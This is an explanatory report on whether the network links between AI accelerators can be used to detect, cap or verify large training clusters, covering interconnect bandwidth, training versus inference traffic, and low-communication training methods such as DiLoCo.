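# Chip interconnects and AI oversight: whether network links can be used to monitor or limit large training clusters

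## How AI chips are joined into clusters, and why regulators look at the links

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips that work together on one computing job, such as training a model. Engineers call these chips accelerators because they do the arithmetic of AI much faster than ordinary processors. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are well-known examples. The links, switches and network cards that carry data between accelerators make up the cluster's interconnect.

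To train a large model on thousands of accelerators in a reasonable time, a company must join them with fast links. Some researchers and officials who want oversight of AI training have therefore proposed using these links to find large clusters, limit their size, or check what they are doing.

### From one chip to a campus

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Network makers usually give it in gigabits per second (Gb/s) and chip makers in gigabytes per second (GB/s). One byte is eight bits, so a 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB/s. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* uses both units, listing 400 Gb/s for a server's network cards and, one line later, 900 GB/s for the links between its chips. The 900 GB/s figure also adds together the traffic in both directions. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) gives the bandwidth of NVIDIA's H100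 accelerator in bytes and in one direction: 450 GB/s per chip inside the server and 50 GB/s outside it.

The H100 is no longer NVIDIA's newest accelerator, but it remains a common yardstick. The table follows data outward from one of them.

| From one H100 to | Route | Approximate bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Its own memory | Wiring inside the chip package | 3,000 GB/s |
| Another chip in the same server | Scale-up network | 450 GB/s each way |
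| A chip in another server, in the same rack or nearby | Scale-out network | 50 GB/s each way |
| A chip in a distant part of the campus | Scale-out network, through a top layer of switches with reduced capacity | 7 GB/s each way |

A node is one server that holds several accelerators. According to NVIDIA, the DGX H100 holds eight H100s, weighs 130 kg and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. It also contains four switches. A switch receives data through one of its many ports and forwards it through another towards its destination. Each H100 connects to all four switches, so any two chips can exchange data while the others do the same. These links form a scale-up network, which is the fastest network in a cluster. It joins accelerators in one server, one rack or a small group of racks so closely that they work almost as one machine.

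In an H100 cluster, the scale-up network connects only the chips within a server, so servers in the same rack communicate over a slower network. NVIDIA's later GB200 NVL72 extends the scale-up network to 72 chips in one rack. According to NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, the wiring consists of more than 5,000 coaxial cables and carries 130 terabytes per second in total. That is about 1.8 TB/s per chip, or 900 GB/s each way if NVIDIA has again counted both directions. Patel and colleagues rank the move from 8 chips to 72 among the main reasons for a roughly fourteenfold fall in the cost of inference (running a trained model to produce outputs) with large models. Fast links therefore serve the everyday use of AI as well as training, which complicates any plan to restrict them.

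An H100 server exchanges data with other servers through network cards, which connect it to a network. The DGX H100 has eight of these cards for cluster traffic, one for each accelerator. They connect to the scale-out network, the data-centre network that joins many scale-up groups into a cluster. It is slower than the links within each group.

This network costs more over longer distances. Copper cables work for links shorter than about 3 metres. Longer links use glass fibre and need an optical transceiver at each end, which is a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. According to *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), the cheaper transceivers work up to about 50 metres. Those that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much, and those for longer distances cost at least ten times as much.

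Builders respond by buying less bandwidth for the longer routes, which shapes the cluster's topology, the pattern in which links join its chips and switches. Full bandwidth between every pair of chips in a very large cluster would take four layers of switches with optics between the layers, and Patel and Nishball report that nobody builds one that way. The usual design has "islands" with full bandwidth inside them and less between them. In one layout they describe, a top layer of switches connects four islands of 24,576 H100s each and has a seventh of the capacity of the layers below. If every chip in an island sends data to other islands at once, each gets about 7 GB/s.

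Amazon's Trainium2 accelerator shows that designers can choose how to divide a chip's bandwidth between the scale-up and scale-out networks. Its scale-up network has no switches. Each chip connects directly to a few neighbours in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Amazon makes two versions. One groups 16 chips and gives each chip 800 Gb/s to the scale-out network. The other groups 64 chips and gives each only 200 Gb/s, because Amazon reassigned some of the chip's data lanes from outside links to links within the group. By Patel and colleagues' figures, the scale-out network is 6.4 times slower than the scale-up network in the 16-chip version and 25.6 times slower in the 64-chip version. This commercial product already combines fast links within a group with much slower links out of it, and some oversight proposals would require a more extreme form of that arrangement.

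Those proposals call such a group a pod, meaning a set of accelerators with fast links among themselves, whose links to the outside may be slower or capped. Engineers use the word less consistently. Lockwood uses "pod" for the chips in one high-bandwidth group, 8 in some machines and 72 in others, but notes that some supercomputer builders, including Meta, use the word differently. Google's groups are larger, with up to 8,960 TPUs on a single fast network, according to Patel and Nishball. A rule that applied to "pods" without defining them would cover very different amounts of computing power from one supplier to the next.

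### The case for acting on hardware

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties of compute make it the input on which governments can act most effectively.

The compute used to train a leading model is detectable because it requires thousands of chips in a large building with heavy power and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Patel and Nishball estimated that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts, more than any single data-centre building could supply to a new cluster in mid-2024.

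Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use that computing time. By contrast, anyone with a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can make more copies at almost no cost.

It is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their operations per second, their memory and the bandwidth of their links.

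Finally, few companies make the hardware. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre level and below in 2020, and that TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. They also report that NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. That figure excludes accelerators that are not GPUs, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium2.

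The same paper gives many reasons for caution. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although its authors knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Finding a data centre does not reveal which jobs run in it. Some dangerous models, such as specialised military ones, may need little compute. Close monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and control over compute could give too much power to whoever holds it. The paper therefore recommends excluding small-scale computing from any such regime.

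Progress in algorithms is a more basic difficulty. If developers need less hardware each year for the same result, a fixed threshold gradually becomes less meaningful, even when everyone reports honestly. Hardware can still be a useful point of control, since developers at the frontier have so far used better algorithms and more chips together. But a regulator would have to revise its thresholds regularly, and Sastry and colleagues recommend such reviews.

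### What the links add

The four properties apply to chips whether or not they are connected. Links matter to oversight because chips can train a large model together only once their owner connects them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes high-bandwidth interconnection as essential for training frontier systems with current techniques. During such training, the chips repeatedly exchange their results, and the speed of that exchange limits the speed of the whole job.

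A single faulty link can interrupt a training run. Patel and Nishball considered a cluster of about 100,000 chips in which each link between a network card and its switch fails once every five years on average. They calculated that, with so many links, the first failure would come after roughly 26 minutes. Operators cope by keeping spare servers running to replace failed ones and by restoring lost work from other chips. Any oversight scheme that sets in advance which chips may connect to each other would have to allow for these replacements.

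Because training a large model depends on fast links between chips, regulators could limit those links, a narrower restriction than banning chip sales. Sastry and colleagues sketch a design in which chips communicate at full speed within an approved group and very slowly with anything else. The owner could run smaller jobs as before, but could not efficiently combine many groups to train a large model. They present this as a research direction and stress that nobody has proved it feasible.

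Links also matter for checking whether a report about training is complete. Suppose a developer declares a training run on 10,000 accelerators, and a tamper-proof meter on each one confirms the amount of computation. The total is still wrong if another 10,000 undeclared accelerators took part in the same run. O'Gara and colleagues argue that, because of this kind of selective reporting, an auditor needs to know how the cluster was put together and which devices belonged to it, as well as what each device did.

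Using network links to limit or monitor clusters relies on the fact that current training techniques need fast connections. If developers learn to train large models across sites with only slow connections between them, slow links will no longer prevent a large run, and it will be harder to tell where a cluster ends. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to weaken limits on cluster size and reports about workloads the most. They expect it to have less effect on schemes that license individual chips or check their location, because those don't depend on how fast the chips communicate.

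### Performance and standard

A link's performance and its standard can both matter for oversight, and they are independent of each other. Performance means how many gigabytes per second the link carries, between which chips and over what distance. The standard is the set of technical rules that lets equipment at both ends work together, such as rules for the shape of the connectors, the form of the signals and the format of the data. Ethernet and InfiniBand are two standards for scale-out networks, and NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology for scale-up networks.

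NVIDIA lists the DGX H100's cluster ports as InfiniBand by default, with Ethernet as an option, and the cards run at 400 Gb/s under either standard. A legal limit set in gigabits per second would cover the machine in both settings, but the owner could escape a law that named InfiniBand by switching to Ethernet. Speed can also differ under the same standard. Both versions of Trainium2 use Amazon's own scale-out network, but one has four times the outside bandwidth of the other.

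On this evidence, network performance determines whether a group of chips can work as one training machine, and a law can use performance as a criterion without naming a networking standard. The US government did this in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, which made networking speed one of the criteria for whether a cluster had to be reported.

The networking standard may matter more to anyone who wants to observe the traffic or build a control into the equipment. Patel and Nishball found that some builders of large clusters chose InfiniBand, while others chose Ethernet switches from Broadcom or NVIDIA. O'Gara and colleagues point out that equipment from different suppliers can come with different management software, and doubt that regulators could adapt this software to enforce a restriction on every combination of equipment.

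### Tracking, limiting and verifying

Proposals for using interconnects serve three aims. Tracking means finding out who has large clusters, where they are and how their chips are connected. Limiting means making some uses of the hardware impossible or impractically slow. Verifying means letting one party, the prover, show another, the verifier, that it has followed a rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, enforcement and verification, which roughly match these aims, and rates how ready each one is for use.

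Cloud providers already keep records of which chips a customer has rented, for how long, and how the network joins them. Ansari rates using these records for tracking as possible today. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in tests that Ansari cites, but those tests assumed a cooperative customer. Nobody has systematically measured its accuracy when a customer disguises the work.

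A limit on the links has to keep working even though the owner may have the hardware for years and may try to remove it. That requires tamper-resistant parts and a way to replace broken chips without creating a loophole. Slow links between pods would make a very large training run difficult, but an inspector still could not tell from them what the chips in each pod are computing.

Verification has to convince a party that distrusts the prover, without exposing the prover's models or data. Existing law does not provide for this. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools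 for deliberately pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). This made the need for verification more pressing, because a company or country that slowed down would want evidence that its rivals had done the same.

Ansari considers the mechanisms that such an agreement would need most to be the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's accelerators contained them.

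## How much data training and inference send between chips

Proposals to limit or monitor the links between chips assume that training a large model moves far more data than running one. Ordinary training does move roughly 100,000 times as much data as ordinary text inference, though the exact figure depends on how engineers divide the model among chips and which links are measured. Some common kinds of AI work fall between the two.

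### One training step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of layers of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in many small steps.

A step begins with a forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software compares the predictions with the actual text and calculates the error. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates each parameter's gradient, a number that shows how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. If several copies of the model are training together, they now exchange and combine their gradients, which is called gradient synchronisation. The software then adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and the next step begins.

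*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical batch at between one and ten million tokens. A chip can't hold its whole share at once, so it usually works through several smaller batches and adds up their gradients before the copies of the model synchronise.

Memory is one reason large models need many chips. A model with 100 billion parameters occupies 200 GB if each parameter is stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number. Training often takes 4 to 10 times as much memory, because the chips must also hold gradients, optimizer states (records that guide each adjustment to the parameters), and activations (the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next).

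### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a replica, which is a complete copy of the model, and trains it on its own share of the batch. The replicas process different text and so calculate different gradients, which they must combine once per step to keep the copies identical. Each replica has one gradient per parameter, so its gradients take up about as much data as the model. Some versions save memory by storing only part of the model on each chip and fetching the rest when a calculation needs it. One of these, ZeRO-3, sends about 1.5 times as much data as ordinary data parallelism.

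Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips. Each chip sends its activations to the next one in the forward pass, and the corresponding gradients return in the backward pass. This traffic grows with the number of tokens and with the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). Adding layers does not increase the traffic between neighboring chips.

Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside every layer across chips. The chips must combine their partial results about twice per layer in the forward pass and twice more in the backward pass, and none can continue until each exchange is finished.

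Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so a token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts and then back. Every chip in the group may therefore exchange data with every other.

Avesani and colleagues calculated these exchanges for a small model (128 million parameters, 12 layers) on eight chips. The table's amounts for data and tensor parallelism assume a ring all-reduce, whose formula is in the next part.

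| Method | What each chip sends | How often | Amount each time | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for the whole model | Once per step | 448 MB | Scale-out |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations, or their gradients, to a neighbour | Once per pass for each small batch | 50 MB | Scale-out |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | Four times per layer for each small batch | 88 MB | Scale-up |
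| Expert parallelism, one expert per token | Activations of tokens whose expert is elsewhere | Four times per layer for each small batch | 44 MB | Scale-up or scale-out |

Tensor parallelism needs much more bandwidth than data parallelism because chips exchange data more often. On the timings that Avesani and colleagues use, each chip has to send about 39 GB/s on average for tensor parallelism to keep pace with the calculations, compared with about 0.7 GB/s for data parallelism. Even for this very small model, tensor parallelism would use most of the 50 GB/s of an H100's network card. Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a node or another group of chips with very fast links, and run data and pipeline parallelism between nodes.

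If the links between pods are slow, the chips inside each pod can still use tensor parallelism. The slow links hinder gradient synchronisation between pods, which is the traffic that most estimates for oversight concern.

### The traffic of a ring all-reduce

Replicas usually synchronise through an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from all participants and gives everyone the result. If each of N participants sent all its gradients, of size S, to every other participant, it would send (N − 1) × S. With eight participants, each would send seven times the size of the model.

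A ring all-reduce needs much less. The participants form a circle, send data only to the next one along, and divide their gradients into N equal chunks. In the first round, each participant passes on a different chunk, and the receiver adds its own gradients for that chunk. In the next round, the receiver passes on the sum. After N − 1 rounds, each participant holds one chunk that contains the total from everybody. The finished chunks then go around the circle for another N − 1 rounds until everyone has all of them. Each participant has now sent 2(N − 1) chunks of size S/N:

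**data sent per participant = 2(N − 1)/N × S**

In a ring all-reduce, each participant receives as much data as it sends. If each participant starts with data of size S, each sends S when there are two participants, 1.75 × S when there are eight, and just under 2 × S when there are a thousand. An all-reduce can also be organised in other ways, such as a tree, in which sums pass up through branches and the result passes back down. On average, each participant in a tree sends the same amount of data as in a ring.

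Avesani and colleagues tested data parallelism on up to seven single-GPU servers with 10 Gb/s links between them. The formula predicts that each exchange of their small model's gradients would take about 205 milliseconds with two servers and 350 with seven, if the gradients are sent as 16-bit numbers. They measured 170 and 340 milliseconds. With seven servers, the exchange took up almost a quarter of each step, and the cluster trained 4.7 times as fast as a single server, rather than seven times as fast.

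Under this formula, a replica sends at most twice the size of its gradients per step, whether it trains with ten others or ten thousand. Measuring the traffic volume on one replica's links can therefore indicate that it is training with others, but not how large the whole run is, so it would not reveal undeclared chips elsewhere in the run.

### A model with 671 billion parameters

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB as 16-bit numbers. With many replicas, each sends almost twice that in every training step, or about 2.7 TB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, suggest ten seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude for a step. Each replica would then send about 0.27 TB/s on average and receive the same amount.

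Sarbakysh and Moskvin get nearly the same figure by counting differently. They assume that the gradients leave each replica once and return once, and they add the two directions together, so the traffic in each direction is only 0.13 TB/s. A factor of two hardly matters when the gap with inference is so large, but a rule written in bytes per second would have to specify how it counts traffic.

The traffic on each link also depends on how the replica is spread across nodes. If it occupies 16 nodes and they share the exchange equally, each node sends about 17 GB/s, or about 4% of the 400 GB/s a DGX H100's network cards can send together. At full speed, the exchange would take less than half a second of the ten-second step. A link would have to be much slower than normal to seriously delay this kind of training.

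DeepSeek used a different layout to train DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's architecture. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used 2,048 NVIDIA H800 accelerators and split the layers 16 ways and the experts 64 ways, without tensor parallelism. One full set of experts therefore covered 1,024 chips, or 128 nodes, and the cluster held two sets. With two participants, the formula gives S instead of nearly 2 × S. If all the weights were expert weights and each step still took ten seconds, each node would send only about 1 GB/s of gradients. But each group of 64 chips covered eight nodes, so many tokens' activations also had to move between nodes in every expert layer. DeepSeek scheduled these transfers to run during the calculations, so they caused little delay. In this layout, an inspector who looked only for gradient synchronisation would miss much of the training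 traffic.

The data rate also depends on how long each training step takes. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own tests of its Ethernet equipment, in which a step took 2.95 seconds for Nemotron 3 Ultra on 64 nodes and 0.67 seconds for a stand-in for DeepSeek-V3 on 16 nodes. These were test clusters, and a full training run may use larger batches with longer steps. But with a three-second step, each replica of the 671-billion-parameter model would have to send 0.9 TB/s.

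In the same tests, the DeepSeek-V3 stand-in took 0.74 seconds per step on a conventional Ethernet network. When other traffic loaded the network, this rose to 1.18 seconds, while the time on NVIDIA's equipment stayed at 0.67 seconds. Both networks followed the Ethernet standard, so the difference came from how well each one handled the traffic.

These rates are averages, but training traffic comes in bursts. Khashab and colleagues report that in production clusters, healthy chips in a tightly coupled exchange either send at the full speed of their links or wait. Individual messages are a few megabytes and take tens of microseconds. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports measurements of a 145-billion-parameter model in which each chip alternated between sending and calculating, in a pattern that repeated for every small batch. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026)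 includes a profile of a smaller model spread over four pods with idealised 400 Gb/s links, where traffic between pods also surged at predictable points in the step. A meter that reports an average every few seconds records the volume of traffic but not this pattern. Because of the bursts, a cap on momentary speed would affect training well before the average speed reached the cap.

### Inference on one pod

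A pod serving users receives prompts and sends answers, both as tokens. Its chips constantly exchange activations, as they do in training, but this traffic stays within the pod. Separate pods can answer separate users and have no gradients to combine.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10,000 tokens per second per chip as a high estimate for a model of R1's size on current hardware, and two bytes per token. A pod of 72 chips would then need:

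**72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB per second**

A replica in training sends 0.27 TB/s, almost 190,000 times as much as the inference pod. If the replica covers 16 nodes of eight chips, it has 128 chips and the pod has 72. Training then sends about 2.1 GB/s per chip, still about 100,000 times as much as the 20 KB/s per chip that inference sends.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found an even larger gap for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With pods of 128 H100s and a training step of 6.2 seconds, each pod needs 131 GB/s in each direction for training and 85 KB/s for inference, a ratio of 1.5 million. Much of the difference from the 671-billion-parameter case comes from the speed of inference. Scher and Thiergart used published results of about 300 tokens per second per chip, and token traffic rises in proportion to that speed. The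 gap may therefore narrow if chips and software speed up inference and training steps don't shorten to match.

The gap also narrows if a developer runs a pipeline from pod to pod instead of putting a full replica in each. Activations then cross the boundary between pods. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token with 16,384 numbers, which take up 32 KB at 16 bits each, while the token itself takes about two bytes. Counting the forward and backward passes, pipeline training sends roughly 30,000 times as much data per token as inference. Scher and Thiergart give a more cautious estimate of 1,000 times or more, well below the 1.5 million for data parallelism.

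### Training with lighter traffic

Reinforcement learning is the most important case, because developers now use it widely to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, software scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference and can take most of the time.

*OrchestrRL* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a test cluster of 72 H800s, in which 40 chips wrote answers and 32 trained a 14-billion-parameter model. On average, writing took 1.49 times as long as training. The 40 writing chips communicated almost entirely within groups of eight. The 32 training chips exchanged gradients and activations, as is usual in training. The two sets of chips communicated mainly when the training chips sent out updated weights, in short bursts seconds or more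 apart. The writing chips sent their finished answers to the training chips in small messages.

To anyone monitoring only the 40 writing chips, the work would look like inference with an occasional delivery of new weights. But if a developer sent 1.34 TB of new weights to a pod every ten minutes, the deliveries would average 2.2 GB/s, about 1,500 times the pod's token traffic. The developer could try to compress the weights, or send them less often and have the chips write answers with an older version of the model.

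Only the training side needs fast links for gradients, and it may fit inside one pod if it is small enough. Slow links between pods would then slow little except the delivery of weights. Scher and Thiergart foresaw a similar problem with synthetic data. If developers spent most of their computing power generating text to train on, limits on links would not affect most of the work.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves fewer gradients to send, because the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Suppose the adapter for a 671-billion-parameter model is a thousandth of the model's size. Its gradients take up 1.34 GB, and with a ten-second step each replica sends about 0.27 GB/s, still almost 190 times the traffic of the 72-chip inference pod. With an adapter ten times smaller, the ratio falls to about 19, and replicas that synchronised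 only every 20 steps would then send less than the inference pod does.

People normally use LoRA to adapt a finished model, so it would be of limited help to someone secretly training a new frontier model, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin call for research into whether a variant could work for initial training. They have not tested LoRA or reinforcement learning, and warn that limits on links may not work against either. Training methods that synchronise rarely, such as DiLoCo, also reduce traffic, even when training all the weights.

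### Inference with heavier traffic

Large mixture-of-experts models can produce heavy traffic between nodes when they serve users. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek uses separate groups of H800s to process prompts and generate answers. Each prompt group has 32 chips on four nodes, and each answer group has 144 chips on 18 nodes. DeepSeek spreads the experts across all the chips in a group and connects the nodes with 400 Gb/s InfiniBand.

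Heavy traffic between nodes does not always indicate training, because inference with expert parallelism can also produce it. An illustrative model might have 60 expert layers, a width of 7,000 and eight experts per token. In each layer, the token's 7,000 numbers go to eight experts and eight results come back. At 16 bits per number, the formula for expert parallelism gives about 13 MB per token. A chip that handles 1,000 tokens per second would send 13 GB/s, which is a quarter of a 400 Gb/s link's capacity and several times the 2.1 GB/s of gradients per chip in the training example. Using fewer bits per number and better routing can reduce this traffic, and some of the experts will be on the same node as the token.

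The large gap between training and inference traffic therefore appears only at the edge of a group of chips that holds the complete model for inference. A pod of 144 chips would contain all the expert traffic of DeepSeek's writing group. The 128-chip pod in Scher and Thiergart's example is too small, so DeepSeek would have to rearrange the model, which might reduce efficiency.

Inference also sends data between chips when one group of chips reads the prompt and another writes the answer. As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token, called the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token of the answer. The first group has to send this cache to the second. For a model that stores 2,000 16-bit numbers per token in each of 100 layers, the cache for a 10,000-token prompt is 4 GB, while the prompt itself is about 20 KB. Sending the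 cache at 1.44 MB/s would take about 46 minutes. Some models compress the cache heavily, so its size varies greatly between designs.

An operator could avoid this by keeping both groups in the same pod, but that would make it harder to shift work from busy pods to less busy ones. Tan and colleagues built a scheduler that shifts work in this way among groups of chips during reinforcement learning, and it counts the cache transfer as part of the overhead.

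A pod also has to load the model before it can serve anyone. Loading produced a visible spike even in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's four-GPU prototype. A pod limited to 1.44 MB/s, which is enough for its tokens, would need almost 11 days to receive 1.34 TB of weights. Scher and Thiergart calculated that loading Llama 3.1 405B over a 1 Mb/s link would take about 75 days. Any practical limit would therefore need an exception for loading. Weights go into the pod and nothing of similar size comes out, whereas gradient synchronisation sends large amounts of data both ways in every step. A verifier could use this difference to recognise a genuine load, provided that the meters cover every route into the pod. Clusters often have a separate network for storage and management, and meters placed only on the links between accelerators would miss data arriving through it.

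## Training with little communication between sites

In ordinary training, each replica of a 671-billion-parameter model sends about 2.7 TB in every ten-second step. If the replicas trained separately and combined their results only once every 100 steps, average traffic would fall a hundredfold. Researchers have trained language models this way since 2023, in some cases over ordinary internet connections. Their results are the main challenge to the premise that a large training run needs fast links everywhere.

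### How DiLoCo works

The method descends from local stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD is the standard procedure of adjusting a model in small steps on random batches of data. In local SGD, each replica trains alone for several steps, and then all the replicas average their weights. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that researchers have invented this idea several times under different names, often to train modest models on phones and similar devices. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind adapted it to language models in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication".

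One round of DiLoCo has five steps:

1. All N replicas start from the same weights, and each has its own share of the training text.
2. Each replica takes H ordinary training steps alone.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. This gives one number per parameter, which shows how far that parameter has moved.
4. The replicas average these changes, usually with an all-reduce.
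5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, applies the average change to the starting weights, and every replica continues from the result.

If one weight starts at 5.0 and two replicas finish their local steps at 4.6 and 4.8, the decreases are 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.3, so the simplest outer optimizer sets the weight to 4.7. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that momentum gives a much better model than plain averaging.

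The chips inside a replica still need fast links, because they exchange gradients and activations throughout the local steps. Only the averaging has to cross the slower links between replicas. Each exchange is as large as in ordinary training, but it happens once every H steps:

**average data sent per second = 2(N − 1)/N × S ÷ (H × time per step)**

With H = 100, a replica of the 671-billion-parameter model sends about 2.7 GB/s on average instead of 270 GB/s.

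In the 2023 experiments, training across eight replicas produced a model as good as one from fully synchronised training, with 500 times less communication. The models were small by today's standards, and the result mainly showed that the approach could work.

### Average speed and peak speed

Training with a lower average bandwidth can still require a fast link. Under plain DiLoCo, the link is idle for most of the round and then must carry a complete set of changes while the chips wait. Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth a 671-billion-parameter model would need between sites if each step took 20 seconds. The table gives the bandwidth at which the chips spend 50% or 95% of their time calculating.

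| Method | For 50% of time calculating | For 95% of time calculating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 324 Gb/s | 687 Gb/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 10 | 49 Gb/s | 391 Gb/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 4.3 Gb/s | 72 Gb/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 300 | 1.7 Gb/s | 28 Gb/s |

Synchronising every 100 steps reduces the necessary bandwidth about 75-fold if a developer accepts chips that are idle half the time, but less than tenfold if the developer wants them busy 95% of the time. The saving shrinks because ordinary training can send one layer's gradients while it calculates the next layer's, so part of every exchange happens during computation. Plain DiLoCo can overlap the two in this way on only one step in a hundred.

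*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to reduce waiting and the volume of data sent. The first is to divide the model into fragments of three layers and synchronise each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the replicas synchronise one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Every parameter still crosses the link once per 100 steps, but the replicas of a 24-layer model never send more than an eighth of it at a time.

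The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives, each replica mixes it with its current weights. The replicas send each number in four bits instead of the usual 16, but add the numbers in 32 bits for stability.

"Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication" compares its method with ordinary training on a model with one billion parameters and 250 billion tokens of text. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 TB and Streaming DiLoCo 11 TB, 400 times less. Both models ended with the same loss, a measure of prediction error on text the model has not seen. By the paper's figures, ordinary training over a 1 Gb/s link would take 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo 8.75 hours. With unlimited bandwidth, either method would take 6.75 hours.

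The same 400-fold reduction would bring the traffic of the 671-billion-parameter replica down to about 0.67 GB/s. That is still more than 400 times the token traffic of the 72-chip inference pod, compared with almost 190,000 times without the reduction.

Larger models do not necessarily need faster links under this scheme. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, chips training models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters all stayed busy 95% of the time with link speeds between 1 and 5 Gb/s. Each training step takes longer for a larger model, which leaves more time for the exchange.

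### Replicas that do not wait for each other

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all replicas to stay in step, so a single failure can hold up the whole run. Decoupled DiLoCo instead lets each replica, called a learner, train at its own speed and report its progress to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due, the program collects it from the learners that have reported, if there are enough, and waits briefly for slower learners if there is time. It then combines the copies, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends the updated fragment back.

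Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a five-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with eight learners. It scored an average of 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for a conventionally trained model. They then simulated the hardware failures that a cluster of 1.2 million chips would suffer. The eight learners spent 88% of their time on useful steps, compared with 58% for conventional training that could drop failed groups of chips. The researchers used only thousands of real chips, and their largest model had nine billion parameters.

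*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States with 2 to 5 Gb/s between them, roughly a thousandth of the combined bandwidth of the network cards in a single H100 server. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary training. These are the company's own figures, but Google has the data centres to test such a claim.

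The chips used in such a run can change during training. In one experiment, the number of learners rose from four to as many as 16 whenever spare chips became available, which shortened training time by 38%. An auditor who listed the devices at the start would have missed most of those used later.

### How model quality changes with size

Charles and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary training. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight replicas, and searched for the best settings in each case. They used these results to predict good settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, then trained those models. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows the difference in loss from ordinary training, with negative numbers where DiLoCo did better.

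| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, though a regulator might hope for the opposite. The trend is less clear for the largest models in the table. The penalty for four replicas rose slightly between 4 and 10 billion parameters, and there is no result for eight replicas above 2.4 billion.

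Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. According to the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, a model about a tenth smaller, trained with about a fifth less computation, would have a loss 1.1% higher. Using eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters therefore wastes roughly a fifth of the computation. A company that competes on price would care about that, but a developer with no other way to combine its chips might accept it.

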